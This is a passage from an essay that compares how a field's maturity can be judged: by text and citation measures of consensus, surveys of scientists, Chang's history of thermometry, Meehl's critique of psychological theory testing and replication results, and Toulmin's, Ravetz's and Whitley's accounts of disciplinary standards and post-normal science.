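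Sample size could also distort the consensus scores. A longer text repeats common words and accumulates rare ones, so log V tends to grow faster than H, which raises the score. The physics sample for 2009–2011 had 983,417 words and the sociology sample had 58,416. But sample size cannot explain all the differences, because mathematics scored higher than economics, which had a sample of almost the same size, and higher than biology, which had a larger one. Evans and colleagues obtained similar results with broader samples and with phrases of up to five words.

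A more basic problem is that researchers can share a vocabulary without sharing any beliefs. Walt and Schweller both wrote about balancing, bandwagoning and threats, but reached opposite conclusions about whether balancing or bandwagoning is more common. Abstracts for and against the claim that states balance against threats contain nearly the same words. The measure can therefore show that researchers are working on the same topic, which is part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm, but not that they accept the same answer.

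### Following one dispute

In 2010, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure agreement about particular claims, such as whether smoking causes cancer. They mapped the citations among papers on each question and looked at how sharply the papers divided into groups that mainly cited their own members. They found that these divisions become less important to the network as a consensus forms. Evans and colleagues note that the method was not intended for whole disciplines, where some harmless disagreement is normal.

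Fanelli and Glänzel interpreted division in the opposite way. In their data the physical sciences split into separate clusters more than the social sciences did, which they took as a sign of agreement. Both interpretations can be right. Physicists form clusters because they work on different problems, whereas papers on whether smoking causes cancer form clusters because their authors disagree about a single problem. If studies of international relations fell into separate clusters, someone would have to read them to learn whether the clusters were specialties or rival sects of the kind Lake described.

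### Asking scientists directly

Researchers can also measure agreement by asking scientists what they believe. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Each scientist received a short email, usually from an academic at the same institution, asking for an answer on a five-point scale. About a third replied, a good response rate for a survey of this kind, and 93.2 per cent of them agreed.

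This level of agreement seems low for something so well established. Some respondents may think that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and one objected that the virus only triggers the disease, which has many causes. Ignorance doesn't explain the result, since physicists agreed about as often as everyone else. The wording mattered a great deal at CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution. Only 78 per cent of scientists there agreed with the original statement, but more than 99 per cent said yes when Vickers and colleagues later asked whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19.

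Early respondents were also more likely to agree. Halfway through the survey, 95.2 per cent of respondents had agreed, which means only about 89 per cent of later ones did. The two-thirds who never replied might have agreed even less often. Vickers and colleagues treat 93 per cent as a baseline, and would count a similar result on another question as a solid consensus. This is sensible, although the Argentine result shows that the baseline depends on the wording.

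In February 2024 they used the same method to ask astrobiologists whether at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe. Of those who replied, 86.5 per cent agreed. Astrobiologists have reasons for this belief, such as the enormous number of planets, but nobody has yet found life beyond Earth. A survey can produce almost the same percentage for a claim that researchers have tested thoroughly as for one they only consider likely.

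Researchers would also need to repeat a survey to see whether a field is settling its disputes. The network behind these studies has since grown to about 50,000 scientists at 80 institutions. C-SCOPE, a centre for polling scientists that runs a network of this kind, aims to track how opinion changes over time and varies between places. If researchers asked a field the same ten questions every five years, they could see which claims were moving from the frontier into the core, as Cole's distinction requires.

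### What agreement is evidence of

Most of these measures gained credibility by reproducing a ranking that people already believed. Kindel questions whether researchers should validate new measures against academics' opinions about which sciences are hard. The ranking also has a political history. The earliest modern use of "hard" and "soft" science that Shapin found is from 1945, when the engineer Gano Dunn called sciences hard if they could predict results exactly. The terms became common in the United States during arguments over whether the new National Science Foundation should fund social research.

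Some of those arguments had little to do with prediction. Southern senators opposed funding the social sciences because they feared that social scientists would work against racial segregation. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who wrote the plan for federal support of research, also opposed the funding. In 1938 the social sciences had received almost a quarter of federal research money, a much larger share than they received after the war. A measure that matches the ranking may therefore partly reflect prestige and funding. The average number of authors on a paper is a likely example, since a field with more money can support larger teams. But politics doesn't explain why ecologists fall between chemists and sociologists in how they share references, so the hierarchy probably reflects more than its history.

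Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show that a field is mature, because researchers can agree for bad reasons. Watkins's theologians agree because they accept the same authority. Scientists sometimes defer to theory in a similar way. Fanelli describes how biologists for many years published low estimates of the heritability of sexually selected traits, until new mathematical models predicted high ones and the published figures suddenly rose. Agreement would have measured high both before and after the change. Funding can also produce agreement, because if an agency supports only one approach, researchers who prefer another will leave the field and no longer be counted.

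Researchers can also share an error. From the 1930s through the 1950s, most geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia dismissed continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. One American geologist, Arthur Mirsky, later admitted that he had overstated his opposition to provoke the theory's supporters. A survey of American geologists alone would have found a strong but mistaken consensus. Vickers and colleagues think an international survey could have revealed the difference between countries, which would have been a reason to look for bias.

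The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that a consensus indicates knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gave three conditions: the people who agree should use the same standards and mean the same things by their terms, their agreement should appear to rest on several different lines of evidence, and they should come from varied social backgrounds, which makes a shared prejudice a less likely explanation. Working memory researchers would fail the first condition, and the geologists' disagreement across countries was a warning about the third. Surveys can measure how varied the people are, and text analysis might sometimes show that they use a term differently. Someone has to examine how they made their measurements to find out whether their lines of evidence are independent.

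## Reliable measurement and testable theory: the case of psychology

Researchers can check one another's measurements only if they can tell a good measurement from a bad one. Many critics of psychology think psychologists often cannot do this. These critics consider a field mature when it has stable phenomena to explain, measures that researchers have good reason to trust, and theories precise enough to be shown wrong, whether or not its researchers agree. Good measures and theories are hard to develop separately, because testing a theory requires a good measure and checking a measure usually requires a theory. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature.

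### How physicists checked the thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in a 2004 book, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of his figures. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used his own standards. Makers gradually settled on fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them into equal degrees. But thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

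Nobody had a known true temperature to check which was right. A thermometer shows only how far a liquid has expanded, so its user needs a law that connects expansion with temperature. But testing that law requires already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around the problem by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two temperatures, which is 40 on a scale that puts boiling at 80. At that calculated temperature, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and theorists of heat disagreed about that. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than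 De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that required almost no theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers passed, since two filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

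This did not prove that air thermometers show the true temperature. An instrument can agree with others of its type and still be wrong, and Regnault never showed that air expands evenly as it warms. He was also fortunate that no two types of thermometer passed his test but disagreed with each other, because he could not have used the test to choose between them.

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and then use what they learn to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over their own sense of touch. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, in a place where their errors made little difference. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines,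 and he and James Joule worked out small corrections to the air thermometer. Nobody ever had a starting point that was beyond doubt. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that somebody still had to judge when the agreement was good enough to support further work.

### Why better measurement can weaken a test

The psychologist Paul Meehl, one of the two critics Lakatos had relied on, argued that better measurement in psychology usually makes false theories harder to refute, unlike in physics, where a better thermometer helps refute a false theory of heat.

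A typical psychological theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Researchers check whether the difference they find is *statistically significant*, meaning larger than chance would often produce if the groups were the same. But Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that two groups are almost never exactly the same. Children whose fathers belong to different churches will differ at least slightly in how fast they name colours, because religion is related to social class, which is related to vocabulary. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking. Of the possible pairs of variables, 91 per cent had a statistically significant relationship.

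If there is always some difference, a theory with no merit has an even chance of predicting its direction correctly. A small study will often miss the difference, so the prediction will usually fail, but a very large study will find it, so the prediction will be confirmed about half the time.

Suppose that two groups of children really differ by 1.5 points on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15. One worthless theory picks the higher-scoring group by tossing a coin. Another gets the direction right but predicts a difference of exactly 3 points. With n children in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is

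15 × √(2/n) points,

which is 3 points for 50 children and 0.3 points for 5,000. Researchers count the first theory as confirmed if they find a significant difference in the direction it predicts, and keep the second unless their result differs significantly from 3 points. Using the conventional 5 per cent level, these false theories pass with the following probabilities:

| Children in each group | Theory that guesses a direction | Theory that predicts 3 points |
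|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 92% |
| 500 | 24% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

Meehl thought that tests in physics usually work like the right-hand column. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978), he illustrated the difference with weather forecasts. Nobody would be impressed by a theory that predicted rain sometime in April, but people would take notice if it correctly predicted how many inches would fall on each of seven named days.

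Swoyer (1975), in a defence of Meehl, conceded that theories in physics need not predict exact numbers. Meehl's argument still holds, because it requires only that a prediction rule out most possible results. Meehl recommended that psychologists who could not predict an exact number should predict a range, an ordering or the shape of a curve. For example, a theory that correctly predicts the order of five groups has passed a test that a random guess would have a 1 in 120 chance of passing.

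The argument is also weaker for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, as Meehl admitted. Such groups differ only by chance and by what the experimenter does to them, and some treatments may have almost no effect. Under his mechanism, worthless theories succeed at most half the time, so it can't explain the much higher success rate that Fanelli found in psychology papers.

### Repeating the studies

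*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) checked those published successes by repeating 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Its 270 contributors chose from small batches of articles so that they could not simply pick the studies they doubted most. They usually repeated the last study in an article, used the original materials when they could get them, and sent their plans to the original authors before collecting data. On average, they had a 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

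Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded. Only 35 did, or 36 per cent. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. Half of the results in cognitive psychology were replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of those in social psychology were (14 of 55).

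The newest large project, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), covered more fields and tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction, 49 per cent of the papers replicated, both overall and among the 58 psychology papers. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications, so the typical effect explained about 1 per cent of the variation between people instead of about 8 per cent.

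The increase from 36 to 49 per cent is not good evidence that psychology improved, because the two projects sampled different journals in different ways. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures across all the fields and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent.

These results are a problem for anyone who relied on the original findings, but they are not unique to psychology. Economics had a replication rate of 42.5 per cent and sociology 51 per cent, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Replication projects in preclinical cancer biology have had similar results. So the replication rate does not follow the usual ranking of the sciences, at least in samples this small (only 24 economics papers). Fields where researchers test many unlikely ideas should also expect more false leads than fields where researchers mostly confirm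 what they already believe.

Meehl's objection would stand even if every finding replicated, because a slight difference between two groups can appear in every study and still provide almost no evidence for the theory that predicted it. Tyner and colleagues add that a replication can reuse the original study's faulty measure and so produce the same misleading result.

### The theory crisis

Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in social and personality psychology are seldom refuted or accepted, and that psychologists just lose interest in them. In the 1960s, for example, many psychologists studied the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals do. A reviewer of 196 papers on it concluded that nobody yet knew how groups outside the laboratory compare with individuals.

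More recent critics call this a "theory crisis". *A problem in theory* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2019) mainly argues that much of psychology lacks a general framework from which to derive specific predictions. When physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, their colleagues suspected a mistake because special relativity rules this out, and the cause turned out to be faulty equipment. But if a study finds that students walk more slowly after a reminder of old age, psychologists have no general theory for judging whether the result is surprising. They can't repeat every published study, and they have no principled way to choose which ones most need repeating. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that better methods will give psychology reliable findings but not a theory that connects them.

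Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, attribute more of the problem to the subject matter. They argue that psychologists have too few robust phenomena, meaning regularities that researchers can detect in several independent ways. Darwin's theory had to fit the fossil record, the distribution of birds on the Galápagos and the results of breeding pigeons, cattle and dogs. Together, these constraints ruled out most alternatives. Few psychological theories have to fit so many kinds of evidence at once.

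The main example is *ego depletion*, the claim that people who have just used self-control, say by resisting a plate of cookies, do worse on the next task that requires it. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In 2016 a group of laboratories ran the same experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Even if the effect is real, a loss of motivation might explain it as well as a limited resource does.

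### Whether the tests measure what they should

Ego depletion research also has a measurement problem. Self-control is a *construct*, a property that psychologists infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. Lee Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955. They proposed judging a test by whether its scores fit a network of laws that connects the construct with other constructs and with observable behaviour. Their proposal faces De Luc's difficulty, since psychologists need valid tests to discover those laws. Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave a stricter definition in 2004, under which a test is valid only if differences in the property cause differences in the scores.

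*Reliability* is the consistency of a test's scores. A vocabulary test labelled as a test of honesty could be highly reliable without being valid. According to Eronen and Bringmann, psychologists usually report reliability, for which they have standard formulas, and pay much less attention to validity. They cite a review of articles in a leading journal of personality and social psychology, most of which gave no evidence that their measures were valid. Another group tested a task that researchers often use to deplete self-control, in which people cross out letters according to complicated rules, and found no evidence that it affected self-control.

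Regnault's comparability was also a kind of consistency, but he tested it by deliberately varying the glass and the density of the air, to see whether things that should not matter changed the reading. Depression scales would have trouble passing a similar test. They often have little content in common, and two people can both be diagnosed with major depression without sharing a single symptom.

Poor measures also protect theories from refutation. Meehl imagined a study of whether social fear affects what people see, in which shy young men meet an attractive but hostile research assistant. If the prediction fails, the theory may be false, but the questionnaire may also measure shyness poorly, or the assistant may not have frightened anybody. Physicists make such auxiliary assumptions too, but their theory of particles helps explain how a particle accelerator works, while a theory about fear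 and vision gives almost no reason to trust a shyness questionnaire.

The last difficulty Eronen and Bringmann raise is that psychologists can rarely change one mental state at a time. In a drug trial, researchers can give one group a pill that differs from the other group's only in its active ingredient. But someone who has to resist a plate of cookies may use up self-control and may also become annoyed or lose interest in the experiment. If the person then performs worse, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed".

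### Psychophysics and the order of reform

The diagnosis does not fit all of psychology. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has had quantitative laws since the nineteenth century. According to Weber's law, the smallest change that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the original stimulus:

ΔI / I = k.

If someone can barely tell 102 grams from 100, Weber's law predicts they will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. The law breaks down for very weak stimuli, but within its range it makes the kind of prediction Meehl wanted.

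Eronen and Bringmann can accept this example because they exempt experiments that vary an outside stimulus and record its effect. Weber's law relates one weight to another, and psychologists can measure both with an ordinary balance. The problem returns when psychologists try to measure the sensation. Gustav Fechner assumed that all just-noticeable differences are equal steps in sensation, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. A century later, S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to their sensations and found that the numbers grew as a power of the stimulus. Under Fechner's law, doubling the stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation, while under Stevens's it multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor. Each law depends on an assumption about how to measure sensation, much as De Luc's choice of mercury depended on an assumption about water. Psychophysics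 shows that psychologists can find precise laws, but it is weaker evidence that they can measure the mind as well as physicists measure heat.

Memory research is a more hopeful example. When Hermann Ebbinghaus began his experiments in the 1880s, he treated memory as a single thing, as ordinary speech does. Later researchers separated memory for facts and events from other kinds, such as memory for skills, and then separated facts from events. Researchers are still revising these categories. Eronen and Bringmann regard this as real epistemic iteration. They think such iteration is harder for a construct like depression, because doctors and health insurers rely on the existing definition.

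Critics agree that psychology needs better theories but disagree about how to develop them. Muthukrishna and Henrich recommend starting from dual inheritance theory, which treats human behaviour as the product of genes and culture that evolve together. One of its mathematical models implies that learning from others is most useful when the environment changes at a moderate rate. Instinct is enough in a very stable environment, and parents' knowledge soon goes out of date in one that changes constantly. Muthukrishna and Henrich say such models reveal consequences that intuition misses. For example, if 100 kilograms of potatoes are 99 per cent water and dry out until they are 98 per cent water, they weigh 50 kilograms, which surprises almost everyone who has not done the algebra. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers*, also urge psychologists to use formal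 theories as tools for developing better ones.

Eronen and Bringmann reply that writing a theory as equations does not give it valid measures or robust phenomena. Darwin's theory succeeded without being mathematical. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that many scientists use formal models to predict only the direction of an effect, and Meehl's objection applies to any such prediction taken alone. Muthukrishna and Henrich could answer that predicting a whole pattern of differences between societies is much riskier, which would be a good answer if researchers stated the pattern before collecting the data.

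In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky distinguish research that tests a theory from "discovery-oriented" research, in which the theory does not strongly imply the hypothesis. A failed prediction in discovery-oriented research is weak evidence against the theory, so the value of such research depends mostly on whether its findings are sound. Reforms such as larger samples and preregistration can therefore help immediately. They help much less when a study claims to test a theory that never implied its prediction.

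The history of the thermometer partly supports both sides. Regnault made progress by setting aside the theories of heat that had left De Luc's question open, but physicists later needed thermodynamics to correct the air thermometer. Research on ego depletion looks more like thermometry before Regnault, and a more elaborate theory of self-control would be premature while nobody can show that the experiments change self-control. Psychophysicists already have dependable findings, so they could test a theory that explained why Weber's law holds in some conditions and fails in others.

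## Working standards and institutions: Toulmin, Ravetz and Whitley

Physicists had to decide whether Regnault's air thermometers agreed closely enough, and no theory specified the threshold. They relied on their experience of what goes wrong with thermometers and on colleagues who could tell careful work from careless work. Stephen Toulmin, Jerome Ravetz and Richard Whitley assessed a science's maturity by how its researchers judge one another's work and whether those judgements have any effect.

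### Toulmin's types of discipline

In *Human Understanding* (1972), Toulmin located the rationality of science in the procedures scientists use to change their concepts, as Pappenheim (2003) explains in *The conceptual foundations of decision-making in a democracy*. Teachers, for example, find out whether students have grasped a concept by seeing whether they can apply it and explain it to others. Toulmin thought philosophers had been wrong to look for this rationality in the logical structure of scientific theories.

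Toulmin defined scientific problems by a kind of subtraction:

problems = explanatory ideals − current capacities.

A discipline's ideals are what its members want to be able to explain, and its capacities are what they can explain now. Astronomers wanted to explain every planet's motion and could explain all of it except a small part of Mercury's, so they knew what they had left to do. Two groups with different ideals will have different lists of problems, even if they know the same facts.

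A *compact* discipline has agreed and realistic aims. Everyone who joins is expected to work toward these aims, which set the standards for judging a new concept or technique. Members also have accepted ways of showing that a proposal meets the standards, and a professional forum, such as a society or a set of journals, where they decide whether to adopt it. Toulmin's main examples came from the physical and biological sciences. A *diffuse* discipline meets these conditions only loosely. In a *would-be* discipline, people hope to build a science but have not agreed on its aims, so they have no consistent way to test new ideas. An argument about a finding easily becomes an argument about what kind of explanation to look for. Toulmin thought much of behavioural science was in this state.

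Experiments alone do not make a discipline compact. Toulmin and Leary, in *The Cult of Empiricism in Psychology, and Beyond*, write that a field may reach a stage where it generates many questions that only careful observation or experiment can answer. They date this stage to the seventeenth century in physics and to around 1770 in biology. Electricians had reached it well before Franklin, but their schools still disagreed about which effects a theory had to explain first.

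A field can also lose its forum even when its members agree on their aims. Soviet geneticists in the 1940s shared their aims and methods with geneticists abroad, but in 1948 the government backed their opponent Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. The geneticists already had a good enough theory of heredity but no longer had anywhere to argue for it.

Watkins's theologian would also meet Toulmin's conditions, since procedures alone don't show that the theologian's aims are wrong for a science. Toulmin wanted to judge procedures by how well they had served the purposes of an enterprise across its history. Pappenheim objects that this helps little with decisions about the future, since supporters of two rival policies may each claim to rely on a proper understanding of past achievements.

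### Research as a craft

Toulmin's forum can function only if its members can recognise good work. Ravetz (1971), in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, treats this ability as a craft skill, which researchers learn mostly by practice and can only partly put into words. He thought error was inevitable in research, so a field depends on its members' skill at catching it.

Ravetz was most interested in errors called *pitfalls*. *Pitfalls of Analysis and the Analysis of Pitfalls* (Majone, 1977), which follows Ravetz closely, defines a pitfall as a conceptual error that people often make because it looks plausible. Unlike a wrong number, which may spoil one figure in an argument, a pitfall can invalidate the whole argument even when every figure is right.

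One of Majone's examples is the habit of treating the ratio of benefits to costs as a measure of effectiveness in all circumstances. Suppose a government can build either a small dam or a large one on the same site. The small dam costs $10 million and brings benefits worth $30 million, a ratio of 3. The large one costs $100 million and brings benefits worth $200 million, a ratio of 2. The small dam has the higher ratio, but the large one leaves the country $100 million better off, compared with only $20 million for the small one. If the government can afford either and has no better use for the money, it would be wrong to choose by the ratio.

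*How Does Social Science Work?* describes a pitfall that is harder to notice, in which a researcher may adjust flawed data when they contradict a hypothesis but forget to when they support it. For example, American government data on labour productivity in the 1970s rested on the false assumption that service jobs never become more productive, so researchers had good reason to adjust the data. Because each adjustment is legitimate, a reader can detect the bias only by asking which adjustments the researcher did not make.

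People usually learn about such pitfalls by falling into them or by working with somebody who has. Ravetz therefore wanted teachers to explain each standard technique by the pitfalls it helps researchers avoid. In an immature field, nobody has yet found most of the pitfalls. Ravetz also called such fields ineffective, because they produce few results that survive retesting and that others can use in new problems. Researchers in these fields have little good work to compare bad work with, so poor studies can pass review without anyone being dishonest.

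Majone suggests that the extent to which a field's members recognise its common pitfalls may be the most reliable measure of its maturity. This criterion is attractive because it doesn't require a field to resemble physics, but it is hard to apply from published writing. Majone notes that very few natural sciences have a standard literature on their pitfalls, while systems analysis, a much less settled field, has a large one. Natural scientists can test their conclusions in practice, and laboratory courses give students a feel for what can go wrong. Applying the criterion would require watching people work, or giving them a flawed study to see whether they find the flaw.

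### When an unready field has to give answers

Ravetz thought that a field in this condition is in most danger when somebody powerful needs its help. He begins his account of the consequences in the 1971 book and continues it in *Economics as an Elite Folk Science* (Ravetz 1994).

A government has an urgent problem and assumes that the relevant science exists. Money and jobs arrive, and the field grows faster than it can train people. It can't simply adopt the standards of older sciences, because many of those standards are craft skills held by the people who work in them. The newcomers copy the visible parts of physics, its mathematics and exact figures. Experimental physicists also put much of their effort into controlling inexactness, but the newcomers miss this because textbooks rarely discuss it at length.

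The field's advisers then have to produce definite answers from poor data. Suppose they estimate a project's benefits at $105 million and its costs at $100 million, and report a gain of $5 million. If each estimate could be wrong by 20 per cent, the result could be anything from a loss of $36 million to a gain of $46 million. A client given that range has no definite answer, so the advisers are under strong pressure to leave it out. Ravetz calls a field that has to suppress its uncertainties a "GIGO-science", from the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". He borrows Andrew Stirling's test of whether researchers express their results more precisely as their measurements become less accurate.

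Finally, the client's needs begin to set the standards. Someone who admits ignorance is less useful than a rival who offers a number, and the field may lose its support if its leaders are candid. From outside, the field can look much like an established technology. Ravetz thinks it can stay credible for some time without any confirmed results, because it gives its clients a reassuring view of the world and a justification for what they do. He calls a field that mainly does this for a powerful group an "elite folk science".

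In an early example from the United States, the political scientist Edward Banfield's *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* describes the belief, widespread by the 1910s, that experts could run government as they ran business. So officials turned to university social scientists. According to the historian Barry Karl, whom Banfield cites, a small group of specialists and influential people would define a "problem" and only then hold a conference to win over journalists, philanthropists and politicians. An article from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) judges that early advisers from political science and sociology had weak methods and few facts about the systems they advised on. It calls them "too ready to claim relevance" and says that they disappointed both themselves and the people who had called on them.

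Outside demand does not always do this kind of damage. Louis Pasteur worked on anthrax because farmers were losing animals, and he succeeded. Farmers could see whether vaccinated sheep survived, so a useless vaccine would soon have lost their support. The clients in Ravetz's examples often could not tell whether the advice had worked, or cared more about having scientific backing for it. The danger seems to depend less on how urgent the demand is than on whether the client can recognise failure and wants to know about it.

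Ravetz later admitted that when he called economics an "immature folk science" in 1971, he had confused being immature with being a folk science. A mature science can also be a folk science. His example is physics. The Pentagon gathered leading physicists to advise on the Vietnam War, apparently assuming that people clever enough to build the atomic bomb would know how to win the war.

### Whitley's two dimensions

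Ravetz attributes bad work mainly to what researchers have not learned. The British sociologist Whitley asked what gives them a reason to learn it. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), he treated each field as an organisation whose members compete for reputation, and compared fields on two dimensions.

*Task uncertainty* is how unpredictable research is. It has a technical side (whether researchers agree on what a method's results mean) and a strategic side (whether they agree on which problems matter). *Mutual dependence* is how much researchers need one another. They depend on each other functionally if they have to use colleagues' results and procedures, and strategically if they have to persuade colleagues that their problem is important. Physics and management studies are close to opposite corners of his grid:

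| | Physics | Management studies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | Low | High |
| Strategic task uncertainty | Low | High |
| Functional dependence | High | Low |
| Strategic dependence | High | Low |

Whitley called physics a "conceptually integrated bureaucracy" and management studies a "fragmented adhocracy". A particle physicist has to use calibrations that others accept, and needs colleagues' approval to get time on a shared accelerator. A management scholar, by contrast, can interview the staff of one company, publish in one of many journals and become popular with managers without convincing most other management scholars.

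Whitley did not think that every fragmented field becomes unified as it matures. A field can stay fragmented for as long as its members can get money, posts and readers without having to satisfy one another. This may explain why measured consensus differs between fields, and it suggests that management scholars could know exactly what is wrong with their field and still have little reason to change it.

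More dependence does not always improve a field, though. If one agency controlled all the money for management research, strategic dependence would rise at once, but scholars might just end up agreeing on a bad theory. Whitley's dimensions describe how much control colleagues have over one another's work, but not whether they use that control to catch mistakes, which has to be assessed separately.

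### Systems analysis under the three accounts

Systems analysts use mathematical models to compare policies. Many of their methods came from military research during and after the Second World War. In 1961 Charles Hitch, one of the field's leading writers, became comptroller of the Pentagon, and in 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt a related system of planning and budgeting. Yet in 1977 Majone described the field's quality control as embryonic. Analysts could seldom check their conclusions directly, and they had no widely shared tradition of criticism.

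Majone traces many of the analysts' errors to their mixed backgrounds. They came from different disciplines, and their training varied from school to school. They developed a common jargon that hid differences in meaning, so that "cost" often meant only money already spent and "average" only the arithmetic mean. They also borrowed techniques from disciplines they only partly knew, and so missed the techniques' limitations.

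On Toulmin's account, systems analysis was at best a diffuse discipline. Its members shared the broad aim of improving decisions, but they could not use that aim to judge whether one model was better than another. They needed narrower aims and a forum that could apply them. On Ravetz's account, analysts had borrowed techniques without learning the craft of using them, so they needed better training and should have promised less in the meantime. Whitley would look at who rewarded the analysts. An analyst whose career depended on a government client had little need to satisfy other analysts, and better training would not change that.

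Whitley's diagnosis has some historical support. Majone lists extensive discussions of pitfalls by leading systems analysts, including Hitch, from 1956 onwards. Analysts had therefore described many of the field's typical errors before its great expansion in government, yet Majone was still complaining about them in 1977. According to Ravetz, the American conduct of the Vietnam War relied on obviously spurious counts of enemy dead. Some of the Pentagon's own analysts doubted those counts, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of skill.

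Ravetz could answer that reading about a pitfall is different from learning to avoid it, and Majone says that the average analyst studied only the parts of a technique that seemed immediately useful. But people choose what to study partly by what they expect to gain from it. Training and institutions probably have to change together, and institutions are harder to change from inside a field. Reducing outside demand would remove much of the pressure, but researchers have the least control over this remedy. Kuhn, who refused to prescribe any therapy for the protosciences, could tell them to wait, but the Pentagon was going to make its decisions whether or not they did.

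### Decisions that cannot wait

Ravetz came to think that scientists often have to advise before they are ready. In a 1986 passage quoted in *Scientific Uncertainty*, he wrote that when policymakers ask what will happen and when, the honest reply is usually "We don't know, and we won't know", at least not in time for the next decision. He and the philosopher Silvio Funtowicz then proposed a way of working under those conditions.

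In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) described issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called work on such issues *post-normal science* because the puzzle-solving of Kuhn's normal science is no longer enough. They drew a diagram with uncertainty on one axis and the stakes of the decision on the other. When both are low, researchers can use the standard routines of applied science. At medium levels, they also need professional judgement, like that of a doctor or an engineer. When either is high, the problem is post-normal.

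This scheme classifies problems rather than fields, so it does not measure maturity. Funtowicz and Ravetz place Galileo's astronomy and Darwin's *Origin of Species* at the extreme on both axes. Scientists in a mature field can also face a post-normal problem, as climate scientists do when they advise a coastal city on how high to build its defences.

Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted everyone with a stake in a post-normal problem to help review the evidence, and they called this group an *extended peer community*. They saw it as continuing a familiar pattern, in which specialists judge basic research, users join them in judging applied research, and clients judge professional advice even though they lack the expert's training.

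People affected by a problem may ask questions that specialists overlook. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that a poison's average level can hide dangerous peaks. If the air near a factory contains 10 units of a pollutant for 23 hours a day and 250 units for the remaining hour, the daily average is only 20. An official who checks that average against a limit of 25 will report that the air is safe. But people who feel ill at the same hour every day have reason to doubt the report. With Lyme disease, local residents noticed a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors recognised the disease.

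Critics worry that this lowers scientific standards, because the new reviewers may lack theoretical knowledge and have an interest in the outcome. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts often lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own. That is true, but adding one group's bias to another's does not necessarily cancel either. Funtowicz and Ravetz's examples support a more limited role for outsiders. Residents helped to discover Lyme disease by reporting something that needed explaining, and laboratory scientists later identified the bacterium that causes it without having to relax their standards.

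Discover Society's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2019) argues that extended review schemes are broader and more searching than traditional disciplinary standards, but not fundamentally different. If so, they need not lower standards, but they can't replace standards that a field has yet to develop. For example, residents can tell an analyst that a model ignores the time of day when they fall ill, but they are less likely to notice that its equations are unstable. In an immature field, the specialists may not notice the instability either.

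Choosing the reviewers is also difficult. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol as a success, because people eventually agreed that the health risk was unacceptable although the evidence was inconclusive. But the companies that sold lead additives also had a stake in that decision, and they had more money to make their case than the parents of exposed children did. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, called the theory "now approaching obsolescence" and in need of renewal, and still listed the legitimacy of the extended peer community as something to be established.

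## Whether a mature science must be unified

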